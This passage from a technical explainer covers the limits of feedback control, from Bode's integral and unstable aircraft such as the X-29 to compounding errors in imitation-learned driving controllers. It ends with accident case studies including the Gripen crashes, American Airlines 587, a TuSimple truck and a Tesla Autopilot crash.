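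Balancing a stick on a hand shows the same limit. For a stick of length ℓ, p = √(g/ℓ), where g is gravitational acceleration, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein assumes that a person can control movements accurately up to about 2 cycles per second, and finds that the minimum sensitivity rises steeply for sticks shorter than about 45 centimetres. Åström instead assumes a nerve delay of 0.07 seconds and gets a minimum length of half a metre. For a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds, the minimum is 4 centimetres.

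### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed the nose up further. The designers accepted a slight instability at supersonic speed because it made the aircraft more efficient. At subsonic speed, the lift acted further forward and the instability was much stronger. Its growth rate reached 6 per second, so a deviation doubled every 0.12 seconds. Flying the aircraft by hand would have been like balancing a 30-centimetre stick.

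Stein had seen several design teams fail to give the controls the required phase margin of 45 degrees. He later showed that Bode's integral could have predicted the trouble. He first estimated the available bandwidth from the limits of the hardware. The sensors limited it to about 120 rad/s, the aerodynamics to 100, the actuators to 70, the bending of the fuselage to 40, and the computer to 30 to 40. He settled on 40 rad/s.

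Next he assumed the best realistic shape for |S|. It rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s, where good control ends. From there to 40 rad/s it stays flat at a peak M, which spreads the amplification as evenly as possible, and above 40 it equals 1. For this shape, Bode's integral becomes

3·(ln M − 1) + (40 − 3)·ln M = π·6

The solution is ln M = (6π + 3)/40, so M is about 1.73. Without the unstable mode, M would be 1.08. Stein built a loop with approximately this shape and found that its phase margin was at most 35 degrees. The aircraft needed an exemption from the specification to fly. Åström reaches a similar figure, 36 degrees, using a model in which the X-29 at first responds to a command in the wrong direction. This response and the instability together force a peak of at least 1.6.

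Neither figure is a strict upper limit, because peak sensitivity guarantees only a minimum phase margin, and the actual margin can be larger. Detailed models of the aircraft examined in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, NASA, 2025) show the difference. In one flight condition, the peak sensitivity was 1.8, which guarantees a phase margin of only 32 degrees, but the actual margin was 45 degrees. In the two most unstable conditions, with growth rates just above 5, the actual margin was 35 degrees, in line with Stein's estimate.

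Grauer confirmed the value of 40 rad/s but not Stein's reasons for it. The airframe began to bend at about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough. The main limit was an actuator that began to lag at about 20 rad/s. In one of the models, the basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 rad/s, which sensor and filter lag lowered to 16. The designers then raised it to 40 by adding lead compensation, which offsets some of the lag by responding to how fast a signal is changing. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware.

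### The X-59

NASA's X-59, built to fly supersonically with a quieter boom, is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a growth rate of up to 3.1 per second. But it is hardly easier to control, because its structure begins to vibrate at about 33 rad/s, half the X-29's frequency. Its designers therefore could not simply add lead compensation, as the X-29's designers had. Like the X-29, it had trouble meeting the standard military margins, and engineers worked out lower requirements for its mission.

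Grauer applied Stein's method to 203 flight conditions of the X-59. With the available bandwidth estimated from the hardware, the method predicted peaks that were too low. Its ideal curve also described individual conditions poorly, even when fitted to them. The margins Grauer calculated directly from the aircraft models were adequate. He concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. It works better as an early warning before a controller is designed. By Stein's rule of thumb, a ratio of available bandwidth to growth rate below ten suggests trouble, and the X-29's ratio was 6.7.

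### When the actuator reaches its limit

All of these results assume that the actuator carries out whatever the controller commands. Once a steering motor or an aircraft's control surface has reached its maximum angle, a larger error no longer produces a larger correction, so the loop is effectively open. The same happens when the front tyres have no grip to spare, even if the steering motor still works.

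When the actuator reaches its limit, a deviation in a stable system still fades, but more slowly. In an unstable system, recovery may be impossible. Suppose a deviation grows by a tenth at every step, and the strongest available correction is 0.05 per step. At a deviation of 0.5, the growth equals the correction. The system can still return from 0.49, but from 0.51 the deviation grows whatever the controller does. Stein stresses that feedback can stabilise an unstable system only locally, within a region determined by the actuator's strength. A poor control program can shrink this region, but no program can extend it beyond the actuator's limit.

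A limit on the actuator's speed is harder to notice, because whether the actuator reaches it depends on both the size and the frequency of the movement. An actuator that moves at most 20 degrees per second can follow a swing of 1 degree to either side at up to 20 rad/s, but a swing of 10 degrees at only up to 2 rad/s. Above that frequency, it moves at constant speed from one turning point to the next, falls behind the command and covers less of the distance. The available bandwidth therefore shrinks when a large correction is needed.

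Stein simulated this for the X-29. The response to small commands overshot by about 100% and then settled. With larger commands, the control surface moved at its maximum speed and its motion became a triangular wave. Commands only slightly larger than these made the aircraft diverge. Early reports attributed the 1989 crash of a Swedish Gripen prototype to the same combination of an unstable aircraft and a rate limit.

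An unstable aircraft needs a minimum feedback gain to stay stable. In Grauer's models of the X-29, the control loop becomes unstable if its gain rises or falls too far. For the backup controller at Mach 0.9, a 39% loss of gain is enough. An actuator at its limit delivers less than the controller commands, which acts roughly like a loss of gain. A test that uses only small movements will not reveal this. If the controller adds up past errors, the sum keeps growing while the actuator is at its limit and later produces too large a correction. Some systems deliberately impose tighter limits to contain a faulty command, and these reduce the room for recovery in the same way.

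### Optimal controllers without margins

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers learned to calculate the best controller instead of shaping it by hand. The standard method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes a linear system with random noise and minimises a weighted average of squared deviations and squared actions. In the resulting controller, a Kalman filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator chooses the action as if that estimate were exact.

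A linear-quadratic regulator that measures the whole state directly and acts continuously has a guaranteed phase margin of at least 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the controller has no guaranteed margin when it must instead estimate the state with a filter.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, only one of which the controller measures. The Kalman filter predicts the state from a model of how strongly each action works. Let m be the actual strength of the actuator divided by the strength in the model. Doyle's loop can be stable only if

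1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

where f grows as the designer penalises deviations more heavily, and d grows with the assumed disturbances. So m has to stay below 1 + 1/(d·f). In this example d and f are always greater than 4, which means that an actuator just 6.25% stronger than the model assumes is always enough to destabilise the loop. As the designer asks for tighter control, the tolerance shrinks towards zero. The controller remains optimal for the exact model throughout, because the cost it minimises contains no penalty for being wrong about the model.

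Controllers learned by trial and error can also be fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a digital version of Doyle's example, in which the optimal controller becomes unstable if the gain rises by 0.07%. They searched for a controller using only reward, without a model of the system. The best one performed 8.3% worse than the optimum on the control objective, and a gain increase of 1.1% was enough to destabilise it. Adding more random disturbances to the system makes the stability margins even smaller in this example. Randomly varying the strength of the actions during training did increase the margins, but it also worsened performance on the control objective.

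Fragile systems also take more data to learn. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on how far a controller learned from recorded data falls short of the optimum. This limit applies to any learning method that produces a fixed linear controller, once there is enough data. In the paper's variant of Doyle's example, making both the sensor noise and the penalty on actions a hundred times smaller means that reaching the same shortfall takes a thousand times as much data. The optimal cost hardly changes, so it does not reflect the added difficulty.

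Lee and colleagues call this example contrived, and the result does not show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. But the problem also occurs in practice. The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors each use more than 300 controllers, mostly designed by hand, to keep their mirrors and other parts in position. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) looked for an optimal controller for one of the mirror-alignment loops and found that purely optimal solutions lay at the edge of stability.

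### Designing for the worst case

Doyle's result prompted much research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins, as *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) recounts. One outcome was robust control, in which the designer specifies a set of models instead of a single one, for example every car whose response differs from the nominal one by at most 20% at low frequencies and 100% at high ones. The controller must then remain stable, and often also perform acceptably, for the worst model in the set.

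The loop stays stable for all errors of this kind if, at every frequency, the relative error of the model is smaller than 1/|T|, where T = L/(1 + L) is the response to a requested change. For the car that steers 0.3 degrees per degree of heading error, the largest value of |T| is 1.47, so the model can be wrong by up to 68% at the frequency where this occurs. With half the steering, |T| never exceeds 1, so the loop stays stable for any error below 100%, and the delay margin triples to 1.18 seconds. However, twice as much of each slow disturbance remains, as the first row of the earlier table shows.

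H-infinity control, a standard method of robust design, automates this choice by minimising the largest amplification over all frequencies instead of an average. MacMillan and McCuller combined it with LQG for LIGO. The resulting controllers had acceptable, adjustable margins and were similar in shape to those engineers had designed by hand.

The guarantee covers only the stated set. If the designer includes only dry and wet roads, it does not cover ice, and adding ice makes the controller more cautious on every road. The set must also reflect how the model's accuracy changes with frequency. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that agree closely with a simple model at low frequencies but scatter widely at higher ones. A phase margin of 45 degrees may be enough for a slow controller on such a drive but too little for a fast one.

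For some systems, every controller is fragile. Robust design can show this before anyone builds the machine, but it cannot fix it. Åström proposes changing the machine by adding or moving sensors and actuators, or by redesigning the process.

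## Why do controllers that imitate a good driver drift off course?

Good drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain thousands of examples of how to steer from there and hardly any of how to get back. When a controller trained on these recordings makes its first small errors, it ends up in positions for which it has few examples. Its errors there tend to be larger, and they take it further off course.

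The simplest way to build such a controller is behaviour cloning. Engineers record what an expert sees and does, then train a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. The textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* traces the method to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 system ALVINN, a small neural network that turned coarse camera images into steering angles for a test vehicle.

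Supervised learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on later inputs. This holds for a program that sorts photographs, but a steering policy's actions change the next camera image. The chapter describes a simple program that learned to steer in a racing game from a person's driving. It made about as many errors on new recordings as on its training data, so it had not just memorised the examples. Yet it failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data from the person's driving fixed this.

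The model x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e, where x is the deviation from the course and e is the error added at each step, shows how this can happen. Suppose a deviation persists if nobody reacts to it, and the expert removes a tenth of it at every step, so that a = 0.9. Because x is always close to zero in the recordings, a clone can learn the right action at x = 0 but little about how the action should change as x grows. If the clone ignores deviations, a is 1 and its errors add up. If it responds to them by steering slightly the wrong way, a may be 1.1 and its errors grow exponentially. All of these policies look almost equally accurate on the recordings.

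### The first steering model at comma.ai

In *Imitation Learning*, George Hotz (geohot) describes this drift at comma.ai, the driver-assistance company he founded. Its first model predicted a steering angle from a camera image, and a conventional control loop turned the wheel to that angle. Models of this kind have very low errors on recordings held back for testing, but on the motorway the car drove for perhaps ten seconds before drifting to one side of the lane. Although it had some tendency to stay inside the line, the system was unusable.

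Hotz attributes the drift to two facts. Each error changes the next image, which never happens in a recording, and successive errors usually point the same way. If a is 1, a hundred equal errors of 0.01 add up to 1. A hundred independent errors of that typical size add up to only about 0.1 because many cancel, but their sum still grows without limit as the drive continues. To prevent drift, later errors therefore have to offset earlier ones.

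comma.ai's first remedy was a second network that estimated the positions of the left and right lane lines. The average of the two positions gives the car's offset from the lane centre, and the software subtracted a multiple of this offset from the steering angle. In the one-line model, removing a fraction α of the deviation at every step lowers a from 1 to 1 − α, so past errors fade. The first version of openpilot, the company's driver-assistance software, essentially used this method.

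Hotz gives no measurements, but the geometry of lane drift makes the account plausible. At 30 metres per second, a constant steering error of 0.003 to 0.007 degrees, depending on how much the car understeers, moves the car 0.668 metres sideways in ten seconds, which is all the room it has before leaving the lane. A camera-based network is unlikely to be that accurate. The model probably corrected some of its drift, or it would have left the lane sooner.

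### A cost that grows with the square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical answer to how much damage such errors can do. Let the horizon be H steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the road. Suppose that in the situations the expert meets, the clone chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the clone would make H·ε of them on average.

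In closed loop, an early mistake may put the clone in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive. There are H opportunities for a first mistake, each with an average probability of at most ε, and none can cost more than H. This gives

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + H²·ε

where J is the expected total cost. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 10, a hundred times the 0.1 that independent mistakes would cause. Beyond 1,000 steps the limit is higher than H, the largest total cost possible, so it no longer rules anything out.

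In some tasks, one small error can cause many more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. One mistake then makes every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With a training error rate of ε = 0.001, the paper's formula gives, on average, 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

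Driving is usually more forgiving, because a driver can recover from most errors. Suppose the expert could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u. If the clone's error rate is ε in the situations its own driving leads to, Ross and colleagues show that its extra cost is at most u·H·ε, which grows only in proportion to the horizon H. In DAgger, the training method they propose, the expert supplies the right action for those situations. *An Invitation to Imitation* suggests treating the horizon as the time over which one mistake can have effects. If a car gets back to the centre of its lane within three seconds, the relevant horizon is three seconds, however long the trip.

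*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without such an assumption, no learning method can avoid error that grows with the square of the horizon, even if it can question the expert during practice. In a situation no one has demonstrated, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where its own actions would lead.

### When a longer drive costs nothing extra

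Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the horizon penalty disappears in some settings. They train the policy to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible, which is also how language models learn to predict text. They then analyze whole drives instead of single steps.

Let p be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once during a drive. The two drive identically until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever one is driving. A drive loses nothing if they never disagree, and otherwise loses at most R, the highest total reward a drive can earn, no matter how many errors follow the first. The expected loss is therefore at most R·p.

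Longer drives do not make p harder to keep small. Each recorded drive rules out every candidate policy that disagrees with the expert anywhere along it, and a longer drive offers more chances to catch a bad candidate. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ 8·R·ln(2N/δ)/n

where N is the number of candidate policies and n the number of recorded drives. With a million candidates, 10,000 drives and δ = 1%, the loss is at most 1.5% of R, whether a drive has 100 steps or 100,000.

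The expert must be among the candidates, and the policy must use the same rule at every step. If the rule could differ at each step, ln N would grow in proportion to the horizon and the penalty would return. Foster and colleagues use this point to reconcile their result with the earlier limits. Nearly all practical policies use one rule throughout. The total reward must also stay fixed as drives get longer. If the reward can reach 1 at each step, then R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square.

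Foster and colleagues varied the task length and the number of demonstrations in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. For the same number of demonstrations, the robot's loss was about the same at every task length, and the loss in the game fell slightly as the task got longer.

### Steering angles never match exactly

Both analyses count an action as correct only if it is identical to the expert's. A steering policy can only approximate the expert's angle, so if the expert steers 2 degrees, steering 2.001 degrees counts as a mistake, just as 40 degrees would.

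Simchowitz and colleagues show that the standard fails completely for continuous actions. When a learner estimates a curve of limited steepness from n exact points on it, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case the estimate almost never equals the true value at a new point, however large n is. For steering, this makes both ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound and p in the analysis of Foster and colleagues equal to 1. The first bound then permits a cost of H² and the second a loss of the entire reward, so both still hold but are uninformative.

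An expert whose actions vary randomly is an exception, because a policy can match the distribution of the expert's actions without matching each one. Continuous actions also don't always cause trouble in practice. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' work used continuous actions, and its loss did not grow with the horizon.

Engineers can also divide the range of steering angles into bins, so that the policy only has to choose a bin. This leaves a rounding error that more data cannot remove. With 256 equal bins between −30 and 30 degrees at the front wheels, the error can reach 0.12 degrees, which is more than the no-slip tolerance of 0.075 degrees at 30 metres per second. Whether it matters depends on whether the closed loop reduces or amplifies it.

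Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the effect of rounding actions grows no faster than a power of the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that a small change in the state only slightly changes the probability of choosing a noticeably different action. With only the ordinary kind of smoothness, where a small change in the state causes a small change in the action, the effect can still grow exponentially. A scheme that learns its bins from data can have a tiny rounding error on the expert's drives and still violate the probabilistic condition, while evenly spaced bins are less prone to this problem.

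### Two systems that look alike

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning errors can grow exponentially even in systems that seem safe. Their systems are *incrementally stable* (defined earlier with C and ρ), meaning that the effect of any difference fades exponentially, both without a controller and with the expert in control.

The proof centers on two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has a state of two numbers, x and y, and the controller can add something to both at every step. With one choice of the paper's parameter, x changes as follows.

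| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x with no action | 1.25·x + 0.375·y | −0.94·x + 0.375·y |
| What the expert adds to x | −1.25·x − 0.375·y | 0.94·x − 0.375·y |
| Next x with the expert | 0 | 0 |
| What the clone adds to x | k·x − 0.375·y | k·x − 0.375·y |
| Next x with the clone | (1.25 + k)·x | (−0.94 + k)·x |

The demonstrations start with x at zero, and the expert keeps it there while y halves at every step. They are identical in both systems, although the two experts react to x in opposite directions. A clone can learn from the demonstrations to add −0.375·y, but it can't learn k, its reaction to x.

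The clone is stable in system A only if k is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in system B only if k is between −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges do not overlap, so no k makes the clone stable in both systems. The best compromise, k = −0.16, makes x grow by about 9% per step in both.

A clone can destabilise a system that is stable when left alone. In system A, a positive x lowers y at the next step, and the lower y then pulls x back down. The clone cancels this pull by copying the expert's −0.375·y. The expert cancels it too, but stays stable because it also corrects x directly, and that correction never appears in the demonstrations. A controller that did nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not be imitating the expert.

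So far nothing has pushed x away from zero. The full construction adds a second region of states, where half of the drives begin. There the expert's first action follows a complicated curve and brings x exactly to zero. A clone that has learned the curve from a finite number of drives leaves x slightly off zero, and the instability then multiplies that error at every step.

### Growth of 5% per step

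From this construction, Simchowitz and colleagues derive a lower bound. Take any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a simple policy, which is one that reacts smoothly to the present state alone, with any random variation independent of that state. For at least one system in the family,

error in use ≥ C·min(1.05^H·ε, cap)

where ε is the size of error that a good method can reach on the expert's own states, and C depends on neither the horizon nor the amount of data. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. It doubles every 14 steps, so greater accuracy on the recordings again gains little time.

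The cap exists because a policy can avoid the instability by deviating from the expert's observed actions, which causes a fixed error. The cap is lower when the policy is allowed to change its action more sharply from one state to the next.

Changing the training method does not help, since the bound depends only on the form of the finished policy. The bound also covers methods that are given the cost function and optimise it using recorded data. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues instead change how engineers collect data and carry out actions.

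Simchowitz and colleagues also tested the construction in simulation, using a milder version of system A with four numbers in its state. They trained neural networks on 8,192 expert trajectories and ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. During training, the ordinary clone's error on held-out recordings fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did worse than the clones at first, but their errors did not accumulate, and by the end they did better than every learned policy. More complex policies did better than ordinary cloning, especially those that committed to several actions at a time (action chunking). The experiment confirms the mechanism, but only in a system designed to produce it.

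### How far the result applies to cars

The figure of 5% per step follows from the numbers in the constructed systems, not from measurements of any car, and different numbers would give a different rate. The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that every method of this kind fails on some system in the family, but not that it fails on most systems or on a typical one.

The problem also arises only when the learner has no information about the dynamics. If it were told whether it was controlling system A or B, it could consider only policies that are stable on that system. Engineers know that steering left turns a car with normal grip to the left, so they can rule out a policy that steers the wrong way in response to a deviation. A network that learns only from images and steering angles does not have this information built in.

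Unlike the constructed systems, a car also does not return to its lane without steering. If a policy ignores the car's position, the drift from a constant steering error grows with the square of time. The drift grows exponentially only if the policy reacts to it in the wrong direction or too strongly for its delay.

Finally, the theorem covers only simple policies. A policy with memory could use x's response to its last action to identify which system it is in, then choose k accordingly. Simchowitz and colleagues describe an even cruder method for a one-number system in which only the direction of the right correction is unknown. The policy tries one direction and then the other, and the right one brings the deviation to zero. Many driving models use several past images, but they have not necessarily learned to use them this way.

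The result is worse for systems that are unstable without a controller, where the error can grow as 2^H over H steps, up to a cap. This holds for any form of policy, including one with memory. However, for a horizon of 100 steps, the proof needs a state with at least 43 numbers, while the state of Lee's simulated car has four.

### When the error stays bounded

Compounding stops if the clone's own closed loop is incrementally stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the total error in use is then at most

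C/(1 − ρ)·(2 + s)

times the total error on the expert's states, where s is the steepest rate at which the clone's action changes with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and s = 1, the factor is 30, however long the drive. But an engineer cannot check this condition from the recordings alone. It depends on how the vehicle responds to the clone in states that the expert never visited.

The hardware that carries out the actions is also part of this loop. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses robots whose policy chooses a target position and whose lower-level controller pulls the robot toward it like a damped spring. The resulting upper limit on the probability of failure depends on the policy's error on held-out recordings multiplied by the amplification in the lower-level loop. A policy with a lower error can therefore be the worse choice if its loop amplifies more. The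 limit was tightest for soft, heavily damped settings and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones. Because these are only upper limits and rely on simplifying assumptions, the ranking may differ on a particular robot.

Errors also stay under control if the expert's states are spread widely enough. The clone can then learn how the expert reacts to deviations as well as what it does in the ideal position. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that, for smooth policies with a small enough training error, the error in use grows at most in proportion to the horizon. This holds even if the system is unstable without a controller, as long as the expert stabilises it.

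A calculation in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026), a study of controlling hot ionised gas, shows how much spread is enough. For a driver who steers in proportion to the distance from the lane centre, and a clone that does the same, it reduces to

(steering error)² = (error in reaction)²·(spread of positions)² + (error at the average position)²

where the steering error and the spread are root-mean-square values. The error in the clone's reaction is therefore at most its steering error divided by the spread. Suppose the driver steers back 0.3 degrees per metre and the clone's steering error on the recordings is 0.02 degrees. If the driver typically strays 50 centimetres from the average position, the clone's reaction is off by at most 0.04 degrees per metre. If the driver typically strays only 5 centimetres, it can be off by 0.4, enough for the clone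 to steer away from the centre. A very precise driver is thus a poor teacher of recovery, unless someone deliberately disturbs the car during recording (noise injection).

Like comma.ai's second network, a controller can also recover if another input shows where the lane is. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, by Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, investigates why several models trained on fixed recordings could complete routes of about 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA driving simulator when compounding errors should have stopped them. The models received map points in the centre of the lane, on average 30 metres apart. When the researchers forced a car out of its lane, the model steered towards the nearest point and returned to the centre.

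When trained with only commands such as "turn right", the model TransFuser completed 56% of its routes on average and took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from the lane 0.86 times per kilometre. When trained with these points, it completed 84% and never deviated in this way. But it had learned to head for the next point rather than follow the road, so when that point lay beyond a bend, the car sometimes cut the corner and drove into the opposite lane.

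## Have small action errors caused real accidents?

Small action errors have caused aircraft accidents. Official investigators have traced crashes to pilots and control systems whose corrections were out of sync with each other. The evidence from roads is weaker. Automated vehicles have steered into barriers, but in the best-documented cases either the steering command was badly wrong from the start or the vehicle steered smoothly towards the wrong place.

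Comparing the path the controller intended with the path the vehicle took can distinguish small action errors that grow from wrong decisions and failures of detection. When a small error grows, the intended path is sensible, but the vehicle moves further and further from it. If the vehicle closely follows its intended path into another car, the cause is a wrong decision, or a detection failure if the software never registered the car. Published crash reports rarely contain both paths, so the cause of several cases is unresolved.

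| Case | What happened | Did a small error grow? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripen fighter, 1989 and 1993 | Pilot and control system fell out of step | Yes, though the 1993 stick movements were large | Official investigations |
| American Airlines 587, 2001 | Rudder reversals broke off the tail fin | Partly: short pedal movements had large effects | Official investigation |
| Tesla in California, 2018 | Autopilot steered out of its lane | A slight steering change, with no evidence of amplification | Official investigation |
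| TuSimple truck, 2022 | The truck carried out an outdated turn | No, the command was badly wrong at once | Company and press accounts |
| Avride cars, 2025–26 | Cars changed lanes into other vehicles | Not shown | Recall report and open allegations |
| comma.ai devices, 2026 investigation | Cars hit stopped or slow vehicles | Not shown | Open investigation |

### The Gripen crashes

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen is a Swedish fighter with an unstable airframe that a computer must continuously stabilise. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype began to oscillate while landing at Linköping in gusty wind on its sixth flight. The pilot's corrections made the swings larger, and the aircraft hit the runway and overturned. The pilot, Lars Rådeström, survived.

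Saab revised the control software, but a second crash followed on 8 August 1993, when Rådeström was flying a production Gripen in a display over central Stockholm. As he came out of a low turn, the aircraft responded more strongly than he expected, and he countered with large, fast stick movements. The control surfaces, already moving at their maximum speed, could not keep up with the stick, so his corrections took effect too late. The aircraft stalled within seconds and he ejected. It crashed on the island of Långholmen, near large crowds, but nobody died.

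Swedish investigators attributed the 1993 crash to the pilot's stick movements and a control system that strongly amplified fast ones. Saab and its military customer had known that large, rapid movements could set off growing oscillations, but thought this so unlikely that they did not warn the pilots.

The two crashes are the clearest examples of feedback amplifying an error until the vehicle failed. They are also consistent with Stein's simulation of the X-29, in which only the larger commands made the aircraft diverge. Saab later changed the software so that when the pilot reverses the stick, a control surface moving at its maximum speed reverses immediately instead of first catching up with the old command.

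### American Airlines flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 took off from New York and flew into the wake of a Boeing 747. The first officer repeatedly pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other until the tail fin broke off. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died.

A single full push on a rudder pedal turns the nose until the aircraft flies partly sideways, and the air then presses on one side of the fin. If the pilot reverses the rudder at that moment, the rudder's force adds to that of the sideways airflow. Repeated reversals in time with the aircraft's swing increase both forces.

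The pedals made such reversals easy. On this aircraft, movable stops reduce pedal and rudder travel as airspeed rises. *Previous Safety Recommendations Related to the Circumstances of the Flight 903 Accident*, a section of the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, lists the rudder limits as 30 degrees at 165 knots and 9.3 degrees at 250 knots, roughly the speed of flight 587. If the ratio of pedal to rudder movement stays the same, full pedal travel at 250 knots is less than a third of what it is at 165.

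Air pressure on the rudder grows with the square of airspeed, so each degree of rudder produces about 2.3 times as much side force at 250 knots as at 165. A full push at the higher speed moves the pedal less than a third as far but still produces about 70% as much side force. According to the NTSB's presentation slides, *American Airlines Flight 587* (2004), the A300-600 had the lightest pedal forces of the aircraft compared and among the shortest pedal travel.

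The official probable cause is that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs" created loads beyond the fin's ultimate design strength, and the fin separated. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the US aviation regulator, names the design of the rudder system and the airline's training as contributing factors. The training had encouraged pilots to use the rudder to control roll, and one simulator exercise did not reproduce the build-up of sideways flight and load. The staff draft listed training first, but the board listed the rudder system first in the final version, with two members dissenting over the order.

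The investigators also considered how the pilot and aircraft acted on each other. In their account of such oscillations, a trigger makes the pilot switch to "high-gain" control, responding more strongly to each deviation, and the pilot then has difficulty stopping. According to the NTSB letter, an effective way to end the oscillation is to stop making inputs, but pilots did not learn to recognise its first signs.

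An automatic yaw damper makes small rudder movements to reduce swinging, but continued pressure on the pedal could override it when the rudder was at its limit. In simulations without this override, the damper moved the rudder partly back towards neutral, which reduced the loads but did not stop them building up.

Certification standards set no limit on pedal sensitivity. They required engineers to show only that an aircraft below its design manoeuvring speed could withstand one full control movement followed by a return to steady flight. Most of the airline's pilots believed alternating full pedal inputs were also safe below that speed, an American Airlines manager told investigators, but the aircraft could not withstand that sequence.

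Flight 587 is therefore only partly a case of a small error that grew. The pedal movements were short and light, but they commanded full rudder. High sensitivity made large commands easy to give, and repeating them produced a fatal load.

The same aircraft type had an earlier upset in May 1997, on American Airlines flight 903, during which the rudder went beyond its designed travel limits. The NTSB later attributed this to a rapid increase in airspeed and apparently high pedal forces while the pedal was already at its limit.

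### An outdated command on an Arizona motorway

On 6 April 2022, a self-driving TuSimple truck veered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson and struck a concrete barrier. Neither the safety driver nor the engineer aboard was hurt. According to an internal company report described in the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had engaged the driving system without properly rebooting it, and the truck carried out a two-and-a-half-minute-old left-turn command that the system should have deleted.

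The speed usually quoted for the truck, 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second), comes from comments by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, not from the internal report. At that speed a truck covers 4.4 kilometres in two and a half minutes, so a steering command that old does not apply to the road ahead. The Journal gives no steering angle, but in the no-slip model a truck with an assumed wheelbase of 6 metres moves 1.2 metres sideways in the first second for each degree of steering error.

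TuSimple blamed human error. In a report, it told the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the computer had not been initialised and that nobody should have tried to engage the system. The report, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), also lists a scuffed tyre and a damaged radar unit. In a later public statement quoted by CDLLife, the company described the damage as only a minor scrape.

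The Carnegie Mellon researchers said it was misleading to blame only people. They argued that the system should have refused to engage, should have ignored any command more than a few hundredths of a second old, and should never have allowed so sharp a turn at that speed. TuSimple grounded its fleet and changed the software so that nobody can engage it unless the computer is fully functional. A former engineer told the Journal that this was long overdue.

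The federal truck safety regulator also investigated, and TuSimple later announced that the regulator had cleared the company and imposed no penalties, according to The Truckers Report. That decision does not independently confirm the technical explanation, which still rests mainly on the company's own accounts. Those accounts are consistent on the main point, that the truck acted on a command it should never have carried out.

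Delay caused a large action error here. The command was wrong for the truck's situation from the moment the system engaged, and no feedback loop had to amplify it. The safety driver's correction limited the damage.

### A Tesla that steered out of its lane

A crash in Mountain View, California, shows how little steering it takes to leave a lane. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 approached the area of road that separates the main lanes from a left exit. The car moved left into this area and hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 miles per hour (32 metres per second), killing the driver.

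NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the vehicle's steering to limitations of Tesla's Autopilot system. It also attributes the crash to the driver's failure to respond, probably due to distraction by a mobile phone game and overreliance on Autopilot. An earlier crash had made the crash cushion ineffective.

At that speed, a car with a 3-metre wheelbase and no tyre slip moves one lane width (3.5 metres) sideways in six seconds if its steering angle is held at only 0.03 degrees. But a small steering angle does not show that a small error grew. A controller that mistakes the wrong strip of road for its lane uses equally small angles, and its feedback keeps the car accurately on the wrong path. The investigators' explanation, that the vision software had trouble keeping to the correct lane, fits this kind of mistake better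 than it fits a loop that amplified its own errors.

### The Avride recall

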